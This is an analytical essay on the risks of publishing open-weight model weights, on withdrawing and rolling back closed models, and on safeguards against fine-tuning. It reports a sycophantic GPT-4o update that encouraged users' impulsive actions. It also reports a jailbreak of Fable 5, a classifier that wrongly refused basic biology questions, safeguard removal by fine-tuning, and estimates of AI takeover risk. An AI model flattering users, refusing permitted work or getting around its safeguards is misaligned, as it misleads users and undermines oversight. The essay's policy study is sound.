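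The analyst asks what open-weight models add only after these steps. In this case they added a good deal, because anyone could fine-tune one to depict a particular person and share that version with people who had no technical skill. The last two steps are to judge how easily defences could adapt and to state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was considerable and that plausible defences seemed hard to carry out.

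They reached the opposite conclusion about automated searches for software flaws, rating the marginal risk as low. Attackers already had tools for these searches, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open-weight models. They assumed that defenders would keep their better access to tools and that improving models would not dramatically shift the balance towards attackers.

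Newer evidence casts doubt on those assumptions. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai. The model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Exploiting a published fix is a different threat from finding an unknown flaw and needs its own analysis. Still, a low estimate from 2024 cannot settle whether a model should be released in 2026.

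Kapoor and colleagues also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out part of the analysis. A study might show, for instance, that an open-weight model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens but not check whether the same information is on the internet. A study with such a gap leaves open whether the model adds risk. The framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits, and it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

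### Marginal risk in US policy

The US government adopted similar reasoning in July 2024. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), counted a risk from published weights as marginal only if it was greater than each of three others: the risk from closed models, the risk from smaller models or other technologies such as search engines, and the risk from weights already in circulation. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and track how long open-weight models take to match closed ones.

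NTIA recognised that, under this plan, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after the dangerous model was released. It also warned that distributing an unsafe system is not wise just because equally unsafe ones exist.

Current policy still leaves open-weight models mostly alone. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release. The review is voluntary and exempts open models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the review covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and that it may later cover open-weight models if they become much more capable. In November the administration was considering a rule that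 would make US companies disclose their use of Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes this as a way to discourage such use without new restrictions.

The exemption makes sense for an open-weight model that only lets people do what they can already do with other downloaded models. It makes much less sense for the first open-weight model with a dangerous skill, even if a closed model already has that skill, because users can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

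### The time defenders have to prepare

Someone will usually reproduce a capability sooner or later, because it keeps getting cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model:

p = f(i)

Here, i is the money a developer spends on training compute, p is the performance of the resulting model, and f improves over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms need fewer operations. Each year, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. A given budget also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders stay ahead.

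The cost of developing a given AI capability can fall very fast. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computation a dollar buys doubled about every two years, while the computation needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these rates cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy to about a thirteenth in two years. If the same rates held, a capability that costs $100 million to develop would cost about $8 million two years later and $600,000 after four.

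In the paper's main example, a large developer is the first to reach a dangerous capability, a smaller company reaches it later, and eventually an individual can afford it too. By then the large developer has a better model, which it may be able to use for defence, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This defence doesn't work for every danger. Even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one. And if the large developer publishes its weights, the individual no longer has to wait for training to become cheap.

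The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues against trying to keep dangerous models from malicious users indefinitely. A terrorist needs only a fixed level of capability, not the best model, and as that level gets cheaper, the controls would have to become more and more invasive. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute makes the related point that controls on nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium.

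Toner wants governments to use the buffer to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, and help power and water companies improve their security. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) earlier proposed the same general aim of reducing the harm a capability causes once it has spread to a given extent.

Toner values the present delay before open-weight models catch up and supports limited efforts to lengthen it, so this is not an argument for publishing everything at once. Better forecasts also give defenders more time by letting them start work before the capability arrives. Toner concedes that the time may still be too short, especially if a new technique suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Toner also does not extend the argument to the risk of AI escaping human control.

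Attackers may also adapt faster than defenders. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. But defenders use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models because the safeguards on leading American models had blocked its requests, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

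### How far behind open-weight models are

The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on an index of average ability. For each major open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to when its weights came out. Several leading models were roughly two to six months behind at release: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

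Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4, 2026. On December 3 it still led the open-weight models and was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed. Raschka notes that companies may have had private models this good earlier, but outside defenders benefit from that only if the companies warn them.

Other groups have used different measures. Epoch AI combines many tests into its own index of ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from the length of the tasks models can complete. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking skills, including attacks on simulated company networks, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares AISI's 2025 and 2026 results.

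| Source | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---:|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, leading models in mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

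Estimates of how far open-weight models lag in general ability agree fairly well, but it is less clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag grew slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, object to comparing models from different periods on one set of tests, because every test suits the models of its time. They divided the history of language models into three eras and found that in each later era, open-weight models took half as long to match the era's first closed model as they had in the era before, partly because of distillation. Both findings can be true, because open-weight models can match each breakthrough sooner while their average distance from the newest closed model grows.

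An average can hide a large gap in a dangerous skill. Kimi K3 was only about three months behind on Raschka's index. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that when US and UK government institutes tested it on 41 hacking tasks, it never achieved the most severe outcome, running arbitrary code on the target. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on 20 tasks on average.

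The error can also go the other way. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to a closed model from December 2025, but similar in hacking to one from February 2026. GLM-5.2 came out in June, so anyone judging by overall ability would have thought defenders had six months to prepare for its hacking skills, when they had four.

### What a 93-day difference is worth

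Suppose a developer publishes a model that causes 1,000 units of harm a year, and an equivalent open-weight model would have arrived 93 days later anyway. The release adds only the harm that happens in between:

1,000 × 93/365 ≈ 255

After that the harm would have happened anyway, so it makes no difference that the developer cannot take the model back. With a lag of 64 days the figure would be 175, and with seven months it would be about 583. The right lag is the expected time until another model offers the same dangerous skill without enforceable safeguards. For some releases that time is zero, because a comparable model is already out. Amazon published Ergo four weeks after Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, and Ergo scored lower, so judging by average ability, it gave misusers little they didn't already have.

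Even a short delay can prevent most of the harm if defenders use it well. Suppose they need 93 days to build protections that stop nine tenths of the harm. The first year's harm is about 329 units if the developer publishes at once and about 75 if it holds back. The difference is still 255, but that is now more than three quarters of the harm from publishing at once.

The calculation fails if the release speeds up rivals. If rivals would have needed a year to build the equivalent model without the published weights, the release adds 1,000 units, not 255. If a stronger model that causes 3,000 units a year also arrives 60 days earlier because of the release, that adds another 493.

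It also fails if every developer reasons this way. Imagine two developers ready to publish equally dangerous models on the same day. Each correctly calculates that its own release adds nothing, because the other will publish anyway. Both publish, and neither takes responsibility for the 1,000 units of harm a year that follow, although they could have prevented all of it by agreeing to hold back. Small increases also compound over time. If each new model raises the annual harm by only 10%, ten releases raise it from 1,000 units to about 2,600.

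Marginal risk is therefore a better guide for a single developer with no influence over the others than for a government that can set rules for many developers at once. The US government is in between because it can set rules for Amazon but not for Moonshot.

### Expected deaths and larger risks

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt then estimated that publishing the weights of models with that ability would cause around 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. This is a marginal estimate, because it compares a world with such open-weight models to one where only closed models have the ability and their safeguards are good.

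Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. Greenblatt puts the death toll of COVID-19 at about 30 million and thinks the models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would take an increase of about 0.33 points, or less if the pandemics were deadlier than COVID-19. Greenblatt calls the estimate quite uncertain because it depends heavily on how many moderately competent people would attempt such an attack.

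At $1 million to $10 million per life, the deaths would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of publishing the weights are that large. But Greenblatt sees roughly a 30% chance that AI systems take control from humans, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of people, counting all the ways it could. In a world of 8 billion people, that is 1.6 billion expected deaths. Open-weight models could reduce that number by letting researchers outside the companies study and modify them, and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. A reduction of one part in 16,000 would save 100,000 lives.

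This comparison is fragile, because an equally small effect in the other direction would double the loss. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights might also help outsiders make AI more capable, and that this would probably increase the danger. One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used the full DeepSeek-R1 and mostly worked with smaller models, so publishing the largest models might add little to their research. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was quite uncertain.

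Greenblatt does not campaign for such releases, but thinks people whose main worry is AI takeover should not campaign against them either. Greenblatt also thinks developers should at least remove dangerous virology from the training data, which might cut the risk to a half or a third. They should also push for better screening of DNA orders, which could remove most of the risk at this level of capability. Greenblatt expects publishing weights to become harmful on balance once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or can copy themselves and survive without human help.

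## What withdrawing or rolling back a closed model undoes

Greenblatt's comparison assumes that closed models have good safeguards. If those safeguards fail, or the model itself turns out to be faulty, the developer can still change the model or turn it off. Repair after release should therefore be most likely to work for closed models.

### The available steps

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts a developer's options into five groups. The developer can block particular users or admit only approved ones. It can limit how many requests people send. It can restrict what the model does, for example by filtering out dangerous answers. It can forbid certain uses or cut the model off from tools such as a web browser. It can also shut the model down, which can range from taking it off the market to destroying its files.

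A developer can combine these steps. If someone used a model to design a dangerous pathogen, for instance, the developer could limit the model to approved customers who need it for safety and move everyone else to the previous model while fixing the problem. O'Brien and colleagues wrote the toolkit for closed models only.

Much of their advice is about preparation. They want developers to decide in advance what would trigger each step and who has the authority to take it. If an outage could seriously harm a customer, the developer and customer should also agree on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or a human operator.

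Companies took some of these steps before the toolkit existed. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay within 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta pulled its Galactica model after three days because it made things up. Since 2023, OpenAI has rolled back a faulty update and begun moving sensitive conversations to a different model partway through. Anthropic keeps an approved list for Mythos 5, filters requests to Fable 5 and sends the blocked ones to an older model. It is also setting up a team to watch for reported jailbreaks around the clock, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Both companies therefore use much of the toolkit, though they may not have taken it from the paper.

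### OpenAI's rollback of a flattering update

OpenAI began releasing its update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it removed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was therefore in use for up to five days, when ChatGPT had about 500 million users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

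OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why testing did not stop the release. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well on the company's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured flattery. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

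This case complicates the argument that developers learn about faults from use. Use did reveal the problem within days of the full release, but the earlier small trial made the update look better than it was, because people enjoy being flattered.

After the rollback, OpenAI added a test for flattery to its release process and decided that problems with a model's personality could block a launch. It also acknowledged that the update had encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Tuesday's rollback would not have restored the job of a user who had quit on Saturday with the model's encouragement.

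### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users without warning. Three days later, after many complaints, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said GPT-4o would return, and paying users got it back. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes him admitting that suddenly removing models people depended on for work "was a mistake".

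OpenAI reversed its withdrawal of older models within days, but this did not undo all of the effects. According to a Bloomberg Government commentary, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI*, some professionals had built document-processing systems around those models. The systems broke overnight, and these users had lost hours of work by the time the models returned.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o protest. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and 27% expressed an emotional attachment to it. One user who treated the model as a partner in a creative business called its loss "a huge blow to business". The posts came from only 381 accounts, so these percentages describe the most vocal protesters and are weak evidence about the average user.

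*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) followed the movement for eight months and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship with the model, and 28% argued that no other model could adequately replace it. These users were also self-selected, but their posts show that a newer model with better test scores is not always a substitute.

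OpenAI, which by then faced lawsuits over GPT-4o's effects on users, tried again to withdraw the model in 2026. On January 29, it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13 and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The true number was probably higher, because ChatGPT already had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, or at least 100 million a day on average even if each person used it only once a week.

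After GPT-4o's retirement, programmers could still use a version of it through OpenAI's programming interface, and some users were trying to train replacements on its answers. But Wu notes that on February 17 OpenAI also removed the programmers' version that was updated along with the ChatGPT model. The newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024, so people attached to the later GPT-4o could not get quite the same model back.

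OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as an improvement partly because it reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o. The people most upset by GPT-4o's withdrawal therefore probably included some of those it was most likely to benefit. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users could grieve as they would for a friend. When the harm is dependence, longer use makes the eventual withdrawal more painful.

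### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government forced a withdrawal. On June 9, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It had also released Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model but has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defence against cyberattacks. On the evening of June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from both models.

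Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. In the toolkit's terms, the government had ordered a restriction on certain users, but Anthropic carried out a full shutdown.

Officials gave different reasons for the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official said that another company had claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic says the jailbreak was of Fable 5 and came from researchers at Amazon. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export controls,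 told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed it and said the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair and transparent legal process for doing so. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, it objected that one narrow jailbreak was not reason enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. In one case the Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code that exploited a flaw, and every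 model Anthropic tested could do that too.

This argument from marginal risk is a good one for the reported technique. If other models offered the same help, suspending Fable 5 took almost nothing away from attackers. But the tests don't show how dangerous a broader jailbreak would have been. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 differs from it only in its safeguards. The government also had trouble explaining its timing. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, but that the department restricted it three days later.

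The order also had no public standard for ending it. Six days into the suspension, four members of Congress asked Lutnick what criteria the department would use to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

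Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company reports that the classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. Some users complained that the restored model was worse at coding and refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

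The suspension could not undo what people had learned from Fable 5 between June 9 and June 12. If an attacker had used Fable 5 to find a flaw in a bank's software on June 10, the attacker would still have known about it on June 13. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, so it might have been able to identify the attacker and warn the bank, but the bank would still have had to fix the flaw.

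### What a withdrawal cannot reach

Withdrawing a closed model stops harms that depend on new requests, so q in the formula for total harm falls to zero for those harms. A rollback does the same for harms that only the faulty version causes. Neither affects answers that users have already saved, code they have installed or decisions they have made. If Fable 5 wrote insecure software for a company on its first day, that software could have kept running throughout the suspension.

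Withdrawing a closed model doesn't remove abilities that someone has already copied from it. A person who has trained another model on GPT-4o's answers can keep using that model after OpenAI turns GPT-4o off, though it may be a poor copy.

Withdrawing a model also does not end people's reliance on it, and sometimes causes new harm because of that reliance. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, found that some applications failed silently after a developer retired the model behind them. For example, an application that identified dog breeds kept returning "Golden Retriever".

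### Why withdrawal becomes more expensive

O'Brien and colleagues expected dependence on models to grow as more people adopted them and used them for more sensitive tasks. Customers and shareholders would then put more pressure on developers to leave a faulty model running. Tay and Galactica were easy to shut down partly because hardly anyone had built anything on them.

Having more users does not by itself make withdrawal a worse choice. Suppose a fault costs each user an average of $5 a day, and losing the model would cost each user $1 a day. With 1,000 users, leaving the model on costs $5,000 a day and withdrawing it costs $1,000. With 100,000 users, both figures are a hundred times larger, so withdrawal is still better. Withdrawal becomes the worse choice when users depend on the model so heavily that losing it would cost each of them more than the fault does. If losing it would cost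 each of the 100,000 users $20 a day, withdrawal would cost $2 million a day to prevent $500,000 a day of harm.

Kim's study shows how much this dependence can vary. Kim examined the changes programmers made to software on GitHub when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google retired a model. Applications that only sent prompts to the model needed a median of 6 new lines of code. Those that used it as an agent needed 63, and those built on a fine-tuned version needed nearly 700, because the fine-tuning did not carry over to the new model.

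Kim estimates that programmers made 82% of these changes after the shutdown date, although only about 40% of the late changes were clearly repairs to something broken. Longer notice seems to help. The share of late changes was 89% for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, but 13% for an OpenAI programming interface that had a year's notice. Notice is probably not the whole explanation, because 97% of the changes were late for one OpenAI model with six months' notice. The study doesn't count projects that their owners abandoned instead of updating.

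Long notice suits a planned retirement, but a developer that finds a dangerous fault cannot wait a year to act. Customers of Fable 5 had no notice, but having a fallback helped them. The software company Notion moved its customers' custom agents from Fable 5 to the older Claude Opus 4.8 on the day of the suspension, according to IsDown's *Outage in Notion* (2026). However, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warns businesses in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a replacement model may need a new review under a company's contracts or its industry's rules.

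Notion's case also shows how quickly companies can now start to depend on a model. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, about as long as Galactica, but other companies had already built it into their products. Some software adopts a developer's newest model automatically. Opus 4.8 could take over much of the work at this early stage, but switching would have been much harder after a year of fine-tuning and daily use.

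Developers may overestimate how many customers they would lose by withdrawing a model. Kim found that only 8% of the changes moved an application to a different company's model, so planned retirements drive away few customers. A sudden shutdown might drive away more. A developer that stops a model before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, has no customers to move off it.

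## Whether published model weights can be recalled

OpenAI could stop GPT-6.1 Astra before release, and could remove GPT-4o and bring it back, because it held the weights. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse that step. Nobody has found a way to recall published weights. It remains uncertain how far anyone can limit the use of the copies, and how much a developer can do before publication to make them less dangerous.

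### What happens to the files

Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, as is common, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes and fit on an external hard drive. People who download a model may keep it on a private machine, upload it to another site, or fine-tune it and publish the result under a new name. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models in July 2025.

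Some models spread much more widely than others. CAISI found that in the month after its release, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was downloaded from Hugging Face only a tenth as often as DeepSeek-R1 and less than a twentieth as often as gpt-oss over the same period after their releases. But download counts are a poor measure of how many copies survive, because an automated system may download the same file many times and a single download can be copied to many machines.

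Altered copies of a model can be more dangerous than the original. Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can accidentally weaken its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Other changes are deliberate. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, noted that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated sexual abuse images of children. Once a capable team has removed a model's safeguards and published its version, anyone else can download it without knowing how to modify a model.

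The best-known attempt to get weights back followed a leak. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so there was no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that carried the files or tools for downloading them, but the files kept circulating. Within about two weeks of the leak, programmers were running the smallest version on a laptop. In July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

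A takedown cannot delete copies that people have already saved, but it removes the one most people would find first, along with the instructions and the assurance that the file is genuine. If the hosting site acts within an hour, there may be only a few other copies. However, the site may not recognise an altered copy uploaded under another name.

Licences have a similar weakness, because a developer that forbids certain uses still has to discover a violation and find a court that can act on it. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's models for military purposes, which the licence prohibited. Tse and colleagues add that the altered versions people upload later often omit the original model's restrictions.

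### Who installs a patch

A developer that finds a fault in published weights can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch. Many will, because the fault hurts them too. Others may not have heard about the fault, or may have fine-tuned the old version and be unwilling to repeat the work.

The problem grows when many products are built on the same model, because a flaw in it appears in all of them at once and each company has to install the correction separately.

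A patch to published weights does almost nothing to prevent deliberate misuse. A criminal who uses a model to write malicious software has no reason to replace it with a version that refuses. In the formula for total harm, q may fall steadily for an accidental fault as users update, but it stays close to 1 for misuse by people who already have the weights.

### How the same weights become more capable

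Downloaded weights don't change by themselves, but people can train the model further, connect it to better tools or let it use more computing power on each answer. As Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026, improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. Many of these techniques also work on weights that somebody else has published.

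Kimi K3 shows how large the effect can be. In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it made by spending substantially more computing power on this later training of K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. K3 had solved 33.3% of the tasks in the company's test of exploiting real software flaws. A version of K3.1 Pro that Moonshot had not yet tried to make safer solved 90.5%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Another company with enough chips and expertise could in principle have made similar gains starting from K3's published weights.

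In July, shortly before Moonshot published K3's weights, CAISI and AISI had the model attack a simulated company network. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. These scores are useful for judging what K3 could do at release, but they are a much weaker guide to what somebody could build from it three months later, which the tests could not measure directly.

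OpenAI tried to estimate the worst case before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Acting as a well-funded attacker, its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with other open-weight models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. But leading open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that publication might add slightly to the biological abilities people could already get from open-weight models, and released the model.

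This kind of test is much better than examining only the unmodified model. OpenAI's researchers probably knew more about fine-tuning gpt-oss than almost any attacker would, so their result is a reasonable estimate of what attackers could get out of the model in the first months after release. But it depends on the methods the researchers had in 2025, and better methods will eventually get more out of the same weights. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can reveal that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

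Developers can repeat the tests as methods improve, but if a published model fails a later test, its developer can only warn people and help them prepare.

### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

Most safeguards are behaviors that developers train into a model that already has the dangerous knowledge, and further training can remove them. Some developers have tried to erase the knowledge itself through "unlearning", but this often seems only to hide it. Bengio and colleagues found that attackers could reverse such techniques by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. Tse and colleagues cite one case in which ten examples on unrelated subjects were enough.

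A more promising approach is to prevent the model from learning the material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without material on biology that could help someone make a weapon.

The researchers used another AI model to list suspicious terms from 24,453 documents on such biology. They then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of these terms. More than 90% had fewer than two and were kept. The stricter version of the filter removed all the rest. The milder version rechecked some of them with a small classifier and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

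They then tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on subjects related to biological weapons, chosen so that the answers were not dangerous. The filtered models did much worse on these questions, but their other abilities showed no decline. The researchers also tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text, over as many as 10,000 training steps. The models substantially resisted this retraining, whereas earlier safeguards had consistently failed within a few hundred steps.

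The result is impressive, but it does not make the models permanently safe. The largest attack used only about 0.05% as much text as the original training, which used 550 billion tokens, and an attacker with more money could train them for longer. The models were also small and not very knowledgeable. Even the unfiltered one answered only about half of the four-choice questions correctly, compared with a quarter for guessing. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, and the same filter may not work as well at that size.

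The filtered models could also use dangerous information from the prompt or a search tool. A person who had the right scientific papers could therefore get help with them from a model that was not trained on such papers. The researchers reduced this problem by adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, but none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

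Filtering is therefore most effective against people who do not know what information they need. They may be a large share of would-be attackers, but they probably do not include some of the most dangerous ones. Tse and colleagues also describe newer work that puts selected abilities in separate parts of a model, so that the developer can withhold those parts and publish the rest. So far researchers have shown this only at a small scale.

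### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried filtering on a much larger model to reduce a different danger. It had noticed that K3.1 Pro became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training went on. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the later training. For the open-weight version, Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

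The company then compared the two versions on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. Both versions received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the filtered one on 81.0%.

| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's hacking test |
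|---|---:|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without filtering | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Filtering raised the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the published model still succeeded about nine tenths as often as the unfiltered one. It was also far better at hacking than K3. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing both figures, since few developers let outsiders see what a safeguard achieved. But the comparison does not measure how much fine-tuning would restore the lost skill.

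The small effect is not surprising. A model can program well without knowing how to grow a virus, but many of the skills needed to find and fix a flaw in a program are also useful for attacking it. Bengio and colleagues had described this conflict in 2025. A developer that removed everything useful to a hacker would probably also remove much of what its customers pay for.

Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Closed models were already better at hacking, so K3.1 Pro could meet this standard and still have considerable hacking skills. A rival open-weight model from DeepSeek also scored higher than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test.

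AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than before. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5's level on these tests, although neither model completed the hardest network. In June the US government had made Anthropic suspend Mythos 5, even for its trusted partners, but no government could do the same with K3.1 Pro, which anyone could download by November.

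Moonshot's rule looks too permissive because it compares published weights with the best closed models. For people whom the companies behind those models would refuse, the relevant comparison is with the best model already available for download.

### Partial remedies

Published weights cannot be recalled, so the best time to act is before publication. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then to more users through its own servers, and finally as weights. Moonshot also hosted K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights, though for less than two weeks. Until the weights are published, the developer can use all the remedies available for a closed model, including cancelling the publication.

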